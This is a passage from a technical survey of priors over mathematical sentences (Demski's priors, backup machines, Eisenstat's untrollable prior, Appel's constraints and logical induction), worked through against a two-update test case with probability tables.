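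However, the resulting prior is not approximable. Suppose it were. The oracle could then determine how close any estimate was, as in section 2. So a program with the oracle could build a completion that the prior makes extremely improbable:

1. It goes through the sentences in order, starting from PA.
2. If the list so far proves or refutes the next sentence, it adds the sentence or its negation accordingly.
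3. Otherwise, it adds whichever of the two has a probability of at most 2/3, given the list so far.

Step 3 runs infinitely often, and after k runs the list has probability at most (2/3)^k, which tends to zero. But the program has a fixed length ℓ, so the prior gives its output probability at least 2^−ℓ, and conditioning on PA can only increase that probability.

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* contains a similar theorem for machines that can rewrite their output. These machines can replace the oracle by writing "never halts" and correcting the entry if the program halts. The theorem is that no approximable distribution gives every object at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other approximable distribution gives it. Hutter, who supplied the proof, takes an approximable distribution, sorts the objects into ever larger groups, and builds a new distribution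 that gives the least likely object in the nth group n times its original probability. The nth group has at least 2n members, so the new probabilities add up to at most 1. Since n grows without limit, the original distribution can't give every object a fixed fraction of its new probability.

The oracle prior is so general that it includes every approximable prior, and for that reason it can't be approximable itself.

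### Programs that list sentences

Without the oracle, a program can't print truth values in order, because it can't always determine whether a proof exists. But it can list the theorems of PA in the order it finds their proofs. The next idea was to keep the ordinary universal machine and read its output as a list of sentences. One of its programs lists exactly the theorems of PA, and others list the theorems of PA with extra axioms.

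An agent can learn logic by drawing programs at random, searching each program's list for a contradiction, and discarding the program if it finds one. As with the approximations in section 1, the probabilities converge as the agent spends more time on each search.

However, these probabilities are not coherent. A list can be consistent and contain neither X nor "not X". Consider three groups of programs, with H the universal statement from the test case:

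- Programs that list H have a total weight of 0.1.
- Programs that flip a coin for each number x, and list either φ(x) or its negation, have a weight of 0.5.
- Programs that list nothing relevant to H have a weight of 0.4.

H has a probability of 0.1. None of the programs lists "not H", so that has a probability of 0.

One can improve on this by adding to each list everything that follows from it. The coin-flipping programs eventually list a false instance, so "not H" now gets probability 0.5. If A implies B, B is now at least as probable as A. But the probabilities of H and "not H" still add up to only 0.6.

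This is a case of Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed for evidence that doesn't settle how to divide probability between the possibilities. The theory gives H a belief, which is the weight of the lists that imply H (here 0.1), and a plausibility, which is the weight of the lists that don't contradict H (here 0.5). The difference of 0.4 is the weight of the programs that list nothing relevant.

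The two numbers explain the missing probability, but they don't solve the two-update problem, because the agent can still learn φ(0) in two ways. It can keep only the lists that imply φ(0), which raises the belief in H to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25) = 0.29. Or it can follow the usual Dempster–Shafer rule, which drops only the lists that contradict φ(0) and adds φ(0) to the rest. The belief in H then rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25 + 0.4) = 0.13. Making φ(0) an axiom has the same effect as the second method.

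### The modified Demski prior

The modified Demski prior, which Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant developed, makes the probabilities add up to 1 by drawing programs until their lists settle every sentence. It works like Demski's 2012 prior, except that each draw produces a whole list, possibly infinite. The process adds the list to its theory if all of it is consistent with what is already there, and otherwise discards the whole list.

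Checking an infinite list for consistency requires an oracle, but *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes a program that approximates the process. At stage t, the program draws a number of random inputs that grows with t and runs the universal machine on each for a limited time. It then goes through the lists and searches for contradictions for a number of steps given by a tower of t twos, each the exponent of the one before. This number is 65,536 at stage 4 and has almost 20,000 digits at stage 5. As t grows, the probability that a sentence ends up in the theory converges to the right value.

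A prior that draws programs has an advantage over one that draws single sentences, because one program can list infinitely many facts. Suppose three programs each produce a sequence of sentences, and PA proves for every n that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent* uses the program that lists all these facts to show that the sum of the three probabilities approaches 1. It credits the result mainly to Fallenstein.

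But the process still builds a completion from repeated draws and reuses runs that conditioning would discard, so the two-update problem remains. Some programs list one sentence and stop, and if we consider only those, the five-sentence example from section 4 applies unchanged.

Programs that list sentences also learn badly, because they don't have to commit themselves. In the Solomonoff distribution, a program has to write a bit for every position. One that writes random bits loses half its weight with each bit the agent observes. A program that leaves φ(x) off its list loses nothing whether φ(x) turns out true or false. Under the Dempster–Shafer rule, the belief in H after n true instances is

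0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 · 2^−n),

which never rises above 0.2. The programs that list nothing relevant hold on to their weight of 0.4 forever.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* points out another problem with these programs. They can take arbitrarily long to list a sentence φ, so nobody can say in advance how long it will take to estimate φ's probability to within a given margin. The post proposes replacing them with programs that must accept or reject each proposed sentence within a time limit.

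### Backup machines

The last construction in Demski's series goes back to truth values in a fixed order but lets programs correct them. His 2012 paper had already compared three rules for a program that sets the same bit twice: keep the first value, throw out the program, or keep the last value. Keeping the last value allows the widest range of programs, but Demski notes that the resulting prior can't be approximated. With unlimited corrections, some programs never settle on an output, and Schmidhuber proves that no program can determine which programs settle, even in the limit.

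A backup machine may correct its output only in ways that guarantee it will settle. Each cell of the output has an edit mark, which starts at 0, and the machine follows two rules:

1. It may change a cell only while that cell's mark is 0.
2. When it changes a cell, it sets that cell's mark to 1 and resets the marks of all later cells to 0.

Here is the longest possible series of changes to the first three cells.

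| Change | Cells | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| start | 000 | 000 |
| third cell | 001 | 001 |
| second cell | 011 | 010 |
| third cell | 010 | 011 |
| first cell | 110 | 100 |
| third cell | 111 | 101 |
| second cell | 101 | 110 |
| third cell | 100 | 111 |

Read as a binary number, the marks count up from 0 to 7. Every change turns a 0 into a 1 and affects only the marks to its right, so the number always goes up. The first n cells can therefore change at most 2^n − 1 times in total, so every cell eventually settles.

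Demski's post gives a maximum of n changes for the nth cell, which is too low. The third cell in the table changes four times, and in general the nth cell can change 2^(n−1) times. Its mark goes back to 0 whenever an earlier cell changes, and the earlier cells can change a total of 2^(n−1) − 1 times. This error is harmless, since any finite limit is enough to make the cells settle.

The prior over the final outputs of a randomly chosen backup machine is approximable. Every run eventually stops changing its first n cells, so the share of runs that currently show a given string approaches the share that end with it. Schmidhuber shows that the prior is also approximable for a closely related kind of machine, which may edit its output only if the edit moves it later in alphabetical order. A backup machine's output can move in either direction, since only its marks must increase.

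### A machine that finds a completion

A backup machine can imitate any program that lists sentences by filling its output with zeros and changing a cell to 1 when the program lists the corresponding sentence. Demski concludes from this that logic has a positive probability. But if the program lists the theorems of PA, the cells for an undecided sentence and its negation both stay at 0, so the output isn't a completion of PA.

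A backtracking search solves this. The possible truth values form a tree that branches in two at every sentence, and the completions of PA are the infinite paths consistent with PA. The machine starts with any values, reads a 0 as the negation of its sentence, and searches for contradictions between its cells and PA. When it finds that the first n cells can't all be right, it changes the last of them whose mark is still 0.

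This works because a mark of 1 records that the cell's other value is impossible, given the cells before it. Suppose the first three cells contradict PA and the marks are 011. The third cell's current value is now impossible, and its mark shows that the other value is too, so the second cell must be wrong. The second cell's other value is also impossible, so the first cell must be wrong, and the rule changes that cell. If the marks were 111, no combination would be possible, which can't happen if PA is consistent.

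The first n cells eventually settle, and their final values are consistent with PA, because otherwise the search would find the contradiction and change one of them again. The final output is therefore a completion. This is compatible with the result that ordinary programs print completions with probability zero, because those programs can't change what they have already printed. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) explains that, by a theorem Dana Scott proved in 1962, finding a completion of PA is as hard as finding an infinite path through any tree of this kind that a program can describe.

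Because the search program has a fixed length, the backup-machine prior gives completions of PA positive probability, so the agent can condition on PA. The search can also start from PA plus any sentence consistent with it, so no sentence ends up with probability 0 unless PA refutes it.

### Why the conditioned prior may not be approximable

Conditioning on PA means dividing by c, the probability that a run ends in a completion. Let c(n) be the probability that the final values of the first n cells are consistent with PA. As n grows, c(n) falls towards c. For any fixed n, a program can approach c(n) by running the machines and searching for contradictions for longer. But c is then a limit of quantities that are themselves known only in the limit. A program with one measure of effort, t, would have to increase n along with t, and it can't determine how long the first n cells take to settle.

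c is not approximable. For any ordinary program k, we can build a backup machine that searches for a completion but keeps the cells of some obvious theorems, such as "0 = 0" and "0 = 0 and 0 = 0", at 0. It corrects the nth of these cells only once k halts on input n. Its output is therefore a completion if and only if k halts on every input.

Now suppose c were approximable, and let w be the probability of drawing this machine. With a halting oracle, we could compute c and c(n) to any accuracy and find an n for which c(n) exceeds c by less than w. If the machine's first n cells end up inconsistent, k fails to halt on some input. If they end up consistent, the rest must be too, because a later failure would put c at least w below c(n), so k halts on every input. We could then find out whether any given program halts on every input, which is impossible even with a halting oracle.

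The agent doesn't need c itself, only the share of c that goes to a sentence φ, and a ratio can be approximable when its two parts are not. But no general method can find this ratio for every backup machine. Suppose there were one, and let φ be a sentence that PA leaves undecided. Build a machine with three kinds of run:

- With probability 1/16, it imitates a randomly chosen backup machine, so that it can still produce everything the others can.
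- With probability 1/16, it searches for a completion that contains "not φ".
- With probability 7/8, it searches for a completion that contains φ but keeps the obvious theorems at 0. It corrects the nth of them only when the method's estimate of φ for this very machine falls below 1/2 at some stage after n.

If the estimates fall below 1/2 infinitely often, the machine corrects every theorem, and the true value is at least 7/8. If they don't, the third kind of run is inconsistent, and the true value is below 1/2. In either case, the estimates don't converge to the true value.

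Some particular choice of universal backup machine might still give an approximable prior. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 3* leaves this question open and adds that its author and his colleagues hadn't spent much time on it. No later work seems to have settled it. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, which returned to priors built from programs, doesn't use backup machines.

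Demski also describes more powerful backup machines, which mark cells with ordinals. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity, starting with ω, and can't decrease forever. The machine picks an ordinal when it first writes a cell and must lower it with every change. A cell marked 5 can change up to five times. When a cell marked ω first changes, the machine must replace ω with a finite number, so it doesn't have to limit the number of changes in advance. Changing a cell also lets the machine pick new ordinals for all later cells. Schmidhuber had asked whether there is a most powerful class of machines that always settle, and he doubted it.

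### The test case

We can run the test case on the priors without an oracle, using small groups of programs in place of all programs. The strong agent proves the first nine instances, and the weak agent gets them from the machine in about eight and a half minutes. Both start by giving H a probability of 0.1.

| Prior | Strong agent after nine proofs | Weak agent after nine answers |
|---|---|---|
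| Dempster–Shafer | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Modified Demski prior, one-sentence lists | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Modified Demski prior, long lists | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Backup machines | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The first row uses the three groups of programs from the Dempster–Shafer example. The strong agent treats proved instances as axioms, while the weak agent keeps only the lists that imply what the machine reports. If both agents followed the Dempster–Shafer rule, they would keep pace with each other but never get above 0.2.

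The modified Demski prior's behavior depends on how much each program lists. If each lists a single sentence, it behaves like Demski's 2012 prior, and the strong agent learns more slowly. Suppose instead that every program lists either H or a coin flip for every instance, with total weights in a ratio of 1 to 9. The first list the process keeps then settles everything, so discarding a list is the same as discarding the whole run, and proofs and observations have the same effect. The full prior contains both kinds of program, so the paradox remains, though it should be milder than for single sentences.

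For backup machines, suppose that programs with a total weight of 0.1 set H and all its instances to true. Programs with a total weight of 0.85 set H to false and fill in the instances by coin flips, which they never correct. The remaining 0.05 belongs to backtracking searches that start from PA and "not H". They also fill in the instances by coin flips, but correct them when they find a contradiction.

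*The Two-Update Problem, Part 3* suggests that backup machines would solve the two-update problem if the conditioned prior were approximable, and that they would probably avoid the learning problem as well. The second claim seems right, since every program has to fill in every cell. The first is true of the exact prior, where a proof and a report from the machine rule out the same final outputs. But the agents only have approximations. The weak agent has run the backtracking searches so briefly that they still show their first guesses, and it drops the ones that guessed wrong. The strong agent has run them long enough for them to correct their guesses, so it has no reason to drop any of them, and its probability for H is

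0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.85 · 2^−9) = 0.66.

More proofs would bring it only as far as 2/3. The weak agent's probability for H exceeds this value after five answers from the machine, which take 31 seconds. If the weak agent then ran the programs for longer, its calculation would include the corrected searches again, and its probability would also fall to 2/3.

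## A prior that no order of proofs can control

When the agent in the trollability theorem sees a proof of t, it updates on t being true, or on t being provable. Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that escapes the theorem by changing this one step, so that the agent updates on t being the next sentence in a long list. *An Untrollable Mathematician*, which Demski based largely on Eisenstat's notes, shows that an adversary then can't push the probability of an undecided sentence arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and that the probabilities converge.

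### Drawing the list

The construction starts with fixed weights. Each sentence φ gets a positive weight μ(φ), and all the weights add up to 1. A random process then produces an endless list:

1. Draw a sentence, with probabilities given by μ.
2. If it is propositionally consistent with the list so far, add it to the end. Otherwise discard it.
3. Return to step 1.

The prior probability of φ is the chance that φ appears on the list. At every stage the process can still add φ or "not φ", so it is certain to add one of them eventually.

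Sentences are propositionally consistent if some row of a truth table makes them all true. The truth table covers "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and treats any other sentence, such as one that begins with "for all", as a basic claim without internal structure. A list that contains "A and B" therefore can't contain "not A". But if it takes a clever proof to show that B implies "not A", the process may put A and B on the same list. The agent initially gives some probability to lists that PA contradicts, and has to learn from proofs to rule them out.

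So far this is Demski's 2012 prior with a weaker consistency test. Eisenstat proposed reading the list as the sequence of sentences that someone proves to the agent. When the agent receives its first proof, of s₁, it conditions on "the first sentence on the list is s₁". When it next receives a proof of s₂, it conditions on "the second sentence is s₂", and so on.

In the pool of five sentences from section 4 (A, not A, B, not B and "A implies B"), conditioning on "A implies B" being true keeps every run in which it holds, wherever it comes on the list, and gives B a probability of 0.644. Conditioning on its being the first sentence keeps only the runs that start with it, and gives 0.625. Making "A implies B" an axiom gives the same probability as conditioning on its being first. The two agree in general, because after the first n sentences the process continues exactly as if they were axioms.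 Under Eisenstat's reading, these priors take account of a proof by a Bayesian update, although *The Two-Update Problem Part 1* had raised the concern that the way they do so "does not look like a Bayesian update".

### Why the adversary fails

Suppose the agent has seen any number of proofs and they leave x undecided by truth tables. The next draw could be x. Its chance of coming next is μ(x) divided by the total weight of the sentences that the process can still add, and since that total is at most 1, the chance is at least μ(x). The same goes for "not x". Whatever the adversary has shown, therefore,

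μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x).

These bounds depend only on the weights, which the agent fixed before it saw any proof.

Demski's post has no numerical example, so the one below is new. Let A and "not A" have weight 1/4 each, B₁ and "not B₁" 1/8 each, B₂ and "not B₂" 1/16 each, and so on. The implications "A implies B₁", "A implies B₂" and so on get so little weight that we can ignore them until the adversary shows them to the agent.

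At first A has a probability of 1/2. Now the adversary proves "A implies B₁". Only four sentences matter for what happens next:

- A comes up first with probability 1/3, and then A is true.
- "Not A" comes up first with probability 1/3, and then A is false.
- "Not B₁" comes up first with probability 1/6, and then A must be false.
- B₁ comes up first with probability 1/6. The implication no longer restricts A, which is back at 1/2.

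The probability of A is therefore 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, or about 0.417. By the same calculation, the probability of A after k implications is half the sum of 1/j for j from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1.

| Implications shown | A under Eisenstat's update | A under the coin-flip prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.001 |
| all of them | 0.347 | 0 |

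The later implications have almost no effect because they concern sentences with tiny weights. A or "not A" will almost certainly come up before B₁₀ or its negation does, so it hardly matters that A implies B₁₀.

Eisenstat's prior meets all three assumptions that the simplest version of the trollability theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* makes about the prior itself. A program can compute it, it obeys the rules of "and", "or" and "not", and it gives every theorem of PA a probability above 0. It doesn't meet the assumption about learning, which is that the agent conditions on the theorems themselves. If an agent had the same prior but conditioned on "x implies t" appearing somewhere on the list, the theorem would apply and the adversary would win.

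### Why the probabilities converge

The bounds alone would still let P(x) oscillate between them forever. Demski's post rules this out, and one of its readers gave a cleaner version of the first step of the proof. The argument is easier to follow if we consider every draw, including those the process discards. Once x is drawn, the process has settled it, since it either adds x or has a list that already refutes x.

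1. Choose a finite set F of sentences, including x, so large that the sentences outside F have very little weight compared with x. If x has weight 0.01 and everything outside F has a total of 0.0001, then x comes up before any sentence outside F with probability 0.01/0.0101, or about 99%.
2. The sentences in F have only finitely many combinations of truth values. Each new proof can rule out some of these combinations but can never bring one back. From some stage N on, the proofs rule out no more of them.
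3. Compare the agent's probabilities for x at two stages after N, by running the process from each of them with the same draws. As long as the draws stay within F, both runs accept and discard the same sentences, because the same combinations are still possible. In 99% of cases they settle x, in the same way, before the first draw from outside F. The two probabilities therefore differ by at most 0.01.

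A larger F makes the difference as small as we like, so P(x) converges. The limit depends on which combinations survive, and therefore on which sentences the agent eventually sees, but not on the order in which it sees them.

If the agent eventually sees every theorem of PA, each theorem gets probability 1 and the agent's beliefs approach a coherent prior. That prior is Demski's 2012 prior with PA as its axioms, although this result isn't in Demski's post. A set of sentences contradicts PA exactly when some theorem of PA rules it out by a truth table, so in the limit the process accepts the same sentences as the 2012 prior.

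Eisenstat's agent starts without a correct hypothesis, like any agent with a computable prior, yet its beliefs settle. The wild oscillation that Demski and Garrabrant later described can therefore be avoided.

### A known accuracy in a known time

Eisenstat's process checks for contradictions with a truth table, replacing the open-ended search in Demski's 2012 prior. A table for k basic claims has 2^k rows, so the check can be slow, but it always ends, and we can work out in advance when it will.

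The number of draws needed to settle φ is also predictable. If φ and "not φ" have a combined weight of 0.02, each draw has a 2% chance of settling φ, and after 228 draws the chance that φ is still open is below 1%. A program can therefore approximate the probability of φ by listing the possible series of 228 draws, leaving out sentences whose total weight is negligible, and adding up the probabilities of the series that lead to φ. A more accurate answer requires more draws and more sentences, and the program can calculate how many. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the key property of the prior is that φ or its negation is nearly certain to come up by a particular time.

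This applies to the agent's beliefs after any list of proofs. The limit can only be approximated, because no program can determine in general when stage N has been reached.

### How much protection the bounds give

The bounds are very wide for most sentences, because the weights add up to 1 and so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 0.01. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objects that the adversary can therefore still move the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences across almost the whole range. The reader finds this especially unnatural for the instances of a single law, which look essentially the same but can't all have the same weight.

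A numerical example supports the objection. Suppose a sentence has a probability of 1/2, there are a hundred unproved theorems, and all of them and their negations have equal weights. If the adversary proves that the sentence implies each of the theorems, the sentence's probability falls to 1/101, or just under 0.01. The agent recovers once it sees the theorems themselves, but until then its opinion depends heavily on what the adversary chooses to show it.

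Another reader in the same thread calls the way the prior avoids manipulation "a bit cheaty". The agent assumes that future sentences will come from the fixed weights μ, whatever has come before. Even if someone proves a thousand consequences of x in a row, the agent doesn't start to expect another. Demski had earlier hoped to protect an agent by letting it model how an adversary selects proofs. Eisenstat's agent has a model of how its evidence arises, but never revises it. It also expects every sentence to be settled eventually, which is wrong for sentences that PA leaves undecided.

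### Appel's extension

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, published nine days after Demski's post, Alex Appel tries to let the agent learn general rules about which sentences go together. Appel's approach is modeled on the modified Demski prior, in which programs produce lists of sentences. Appel's programs instead read a list and accept or reject it within a time limit that depends on the list's length, which avoids the earlier prior's unpredictable waiting times.

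Appel calls these programs constraints. A truth-table check is one example, if the time limit is long enough, and Eisenstat's prior is the special case where that check is the only constraint. Another constraint expresses trust in some other program t by rejecting any list that contains both "t prints φ" and "not φ".

The process keeps a pool of constraints and builds its list of sentences in rounds:

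1. It draws a program at random and puts it in the pool if the program accepts the list at every stage so far, keeps to the time limit and isn't one that the process has removed before.
2. It draws a sentence φ, with φ and "not φ" equally likely, and asks every program in the pool about the list with φ added and the list with "not φ" added. It permanently removes any program that takes too long or rejects both.
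3. The programs that accept only φ form one team, and those that accept only "not φ" form another. Programs that accept both have no say.
4. The process adds φ or "not φ" to the list, with probabilities proportional to the weights of the two teams, and permanently removes the losing team.

Appel considered settling disagreements with a fair coin. But if the process draws constraints faster than theorems arrive, it will keep finding new ones that fit the whole past and are wrong about the next sentence. A fair coin would side with these half the time, forever. If constraints are weighted instead, the wrong ones lose their influence. Suppose the constraints that always agree with the theorems have a total weight of 0.01. Any constraint that disagrees with them drops out the first time it does so. Each turn on which the wrong constraints outweigh the correct ones therefore removes more than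 0.01 of weight. Since the wrong constraints weigh at most 0.99 in total, this can happen on at most 99 turns.

Unlike the modified Demski prior, Appel's agent can't give positive probability to an infinite list of sentences. Appel considers this unavoidable if estimates must have a known accuracy in a known time. The argument in section 5 about randomly generated completions confirms this for a list of all the theorems of PA. If a computable prior gave that list positive probability, a program could use the prior to tell theorems from refutable sentences.

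Appel thinks the loss is acceptable. An agent can trust a program because the program's past output was correct, and become nearly certain of φ when the program prints φ, without having any opinion about the program's entire future output.

Eisenstat's bounds and convergence come with proofs. Appel's main claims stand under the heading "Handwaving":

- A program can estimate the probability of any sentence to a given accuracy in a known time.
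- The agent can condition on sentences and on constraints in the way Demski's post describes.
- As theorems come in, the agent learns every constraint that holds in reality and that a program can check within the time limit.
- Full truth-table consistency isn't necessary for the probabilities to become coherent in the limit.

The last claim matters because an agent that fully respects truth tables can't be unsure about a huge formula built from "and", "or" and "not", even though evaluating one can take far longer than anybody has. Appel suggests a constraint that takes less computation, which rejects a list only if it contains φ, some other sentences, and the statement that those other sentences together imply "not φ".

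Appel then found that the easily checked constraint accepts some contradictory lists. One example is a list with the sentences a, "a implies φ" and "a implies not φ", which passes because neither φ nor "not φ" is on it. When φ comes up, the constraint rejects both additions and the process removes the constraint. This can happen on many lists, so an agent that looks far enough ahead becomes almost certain that the constraint will eventually fail, however well it has held so far. Appel wants the agent to be able to believe that such a constraint will hold forever.

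One possible repair is to let the process stop when this happens and rescale the probabilities of φ and "not φ" so that they add up to 1. A later edit to the post claims that a program can still estimate these probabilities in a known time, though with very loose bounds. The edit doesn't include the promised proof.

### The test case

Neither post works through Christiano's example, so these calculations are new too. Under Eisenstat's update, proving an instance such as φ(3) has the same effect as reading it off the machine, because in both cases the agent conditions on φ(3) being the next sentence on the list.

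This example uses the pool from section 4, with equal weights for H, nine of its instances and the negations of all ten. Truth tables don't show that H implies its instances, so the agent has to learn these implications first, and they lower the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.0999. The instances then raise it exactly as absorbed proofs did under Demski's 2012 prior, up to 0.50 after all nine. A strong agent that has already deduced the nine instances starts at 0.50, and the weak agent needs eight and a half minutes with the machine to reach the same probability.

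The paradox disappears only because the weak agent now learns as slowly as the strong one. The nine instances only return H's probability to the 0.5 it had before the agent learned what H implies. The same happens with larger pools, because once φ(3) is on the list, "H implies φ(3)" follows from it by a truth table and adds no information. The agent's probability for H is then the same as if it had seen only φ(3), which can't be connected to H by truth tables alone.

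Eisenstat's process leaves H undecided until it draws a sentence that settles it, so a true instance only removes one way H could still fail and can't be a sign that H already holds. However many instances the agent sees, the probability of H can't rise above 1 − μ(not H).

Appel's constraints can do better, because they are hidden rules that the agent can discover. Suppose the pool contains one of two relevant constraints, and the agent doesn't know which. With probability 0.1, it rejects "not H" and the negation of every instance. With probability 0.9, it rejects H but accepts both the instances and their negations, so a fair coin decides each instance. We ignore any constraints that enter the pool later. When φ(3) or its negation comes up, the first constraint always leads to φ(3), and the second does so half the time. Each true instance therefore doubles the odds of H, as in the original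 test case.

PA can't prove H, so there may also be constraints that require every instance and still reject H. The last column of the table gives one such constraint a probability of 0.05 and reduces the 0.9 to 0.85.

| Instances proved or observed | Eisenstat's prior | Appel's process, two constraints | Appel's process, three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
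| 3 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

In the last column H can't rise above 2/3, the same ceiling as for the backup machines. With those machines the weak agent overtook the strong one on the way, but here both agents give H the same probability whenever they know the same instances. For the full process, which never stops adding constraints, this depends on Appel's claim that the agent can condition on new sentences in Eisenstat's way, which is one of the claims without a proof.

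## Logical induction: learning mathematics without conditioning on proofs

Eisenstat kept conditioning as the update rule but changed what the agent conditions on. Another approach is to let proofs change the agent's probabilities in any way and judge the result by a different standard. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) does this with a market in which programs bet on mathematical sentences.

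### The case for dropping the demand

To condition on evidence, one has to know how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. This is easy for some mathematical questions. For example, one can estimate π by dropping points at random on a square and counting how many land inside the largest circle that fits in it. For any candidate value of π, the chance that a point lands inside the circle is a quarter of that value, so the odds formula applies. Proofs are harder to condition on because a theorem holds in every logically possible case. A probability below 1 can only come from impossible cases, and logic doesn't determine how to weight those. The priors of the last three sections weight them in different ways, and all have serious defects.

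The Dutch book argument doesn't show that the agent must condition on proofs either. As Pettigrew argued, a sure loss doesn't show that you are irrational if you haven't done the reasoning that would reveal it. But losing to the same simple betting strategy forever is a fault, whether the bets are about arithmetic or the weather. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no efficiently computable strategy can win unlimited amounts from the reasoner at limited risk. This requirement doesn't specify how the reasoner should respond to any single proof.

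### Sentences as shares

In the market, a share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The price on day n is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. If the price is 0.75, anyone can buy or sell shares of φ for 75 cents.

On each day, the market has a finite list of theorems. The list only grows, and every consequence of the axioms eventually appears on it. For example, the list for day n could contain all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters.

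A trader is a program that writes an order for each day, and the number of shares in the order may depend on the prices so far. The trader must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved in PA, so one can't measure a trader's success by waiting for its shares to pay out. Instead, one calculates what the trader's cash and shares would be worth under every assignment of truth values that fits the day's list of theorems according to truth tables. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount across all days and such assignments, while its possible gains have no limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

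Suppose the market sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents each, and a trader buys one every day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, all its shares are worth $1, and it gains another 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

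A trader's orders must also change continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence χ might amount to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy χ at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones has some price in between at which it does neither.

To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues list all efficient traders, limit each one's losses, and scale down their orders so that together they can never lose more than $2. More of these traders join the market each day. The algorithm looks for prices at which their combined orders gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. These prices keep the traders' combined gains bounded, so no single trader can make unlimited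 gains, because the others can't lose enough to cancel them.

### What follows from the rule

Prices converge. Suppose the price of an undecided sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader that bought one share at each low and sold it at the next high would make at least 20 cents each time, whether or not the sentence is true. Prices converge for any supply of theorems that a program can produce, so the adversary from section 5 cannot keep them moving for ever, even if it looks at the prices before choosing the order of the proofs.

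The limits form a coherent prior. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, for example, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain 5 cents on every share it bought.

Sentences that PA leaves undecided have limits strictly between 0 and 1. The limit can't be 0 because a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. If the limit were 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for its dollar. PA never disproves the sentence, so the trader's possible gains would also be unlimited. The same argument with selling instead of buying shows that the limit can't be 1.

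Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if the shortest program that prints φ is κ bits long, and PA leaves φ undecided, then φ's limiting probability lies between C · 2^−κ and 1 − C · 2^−κ, where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on φ. These bounds hold only in the limit, whereas similar bounds for Eisenstat's prior hold at every stage.

Demski thinks that trust in its later beliefs keeps an agent from wanting to rewrite itself, and logical inductors also have a form of this trust. For any sequence of sentences that a program can efficiently generate, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the market's current expectation of that sentence's price on a chosen later day. An inductor therefore doesn't keep expecting its prices to move in a particular direction.

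### How far it answers the two-update problem

One can also condition a market on a sentence. The conditional price of φ given ψ on day n is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Early prices can be incoherent, so this ratio may exceed 100%. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ only 1 cent, for example, the ratio is 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the conditional price at 100%.

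Despite such days, they prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. The result extends to infinite lists of axioms if a program can list them efficiently and the market conditions on one more axiom each day. Conditioning can therefore turn a logical inductor with no axioms into one for PA.

This partly solves the two-update problem. With earlier priors, conditioning on a sentence and adding it as an axiom gave different results, and it wasn't clear that both results were reasonable. Here both methods give logical inductors for the same theory, so everything in the previous section holds for both.

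The two results can still differ, because the rule allows more than one set of limits. For example, we can add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, each standing for a claim that no axiom mentions. In the limit, a logical inductor gives a positive probability to any infinite pattern of trues and falses that a program can write down. For the alternating pattern "b₁ is true, b₂ is false, b₃ is true" and so on, this might be 1/1,000. There are 3,432 ways to distribute seven trues and seven falses among the first 14 symbols, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one has a probability below 1/3,000.

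If we rename the symbols so that this improbable arrangement and the alternating one change places, we get another logical inductor for the same theory. The renamed market gives the alternating arrangement a probability below 1/3,000, while the original gives it at least 1/1,000. So if ψ is a new axiom, a market conditioned on ψ and a market built with ψ as an axiom from the start can settle on different probabilities for the same sentence, even though both satisfy the logical induction criterion.

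### The test case

Suppose both agents run the same logical induction algorithm, but the strong agent receives theorems faster. Reports from the machine join the list of theorems just as proofs do, so the algorithm treats them alike.

The instances themselves are no problem. Every φ(n) is a theorem and easy to write down, even if it takes 2^n seconds to check. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of φ(n) on day n must then approach $1, however long the checking takes. Otherwise a trader could buy φ(n) whenever it was cheap, wait for the proof, take the profit and repeat, without ever risking more than $1. Eventually both agents are almost certain of instances that neither has checked, so the machine's answers hardly surprise either of them, whereas Christiano's paradox depends on the weak agent being surprised.

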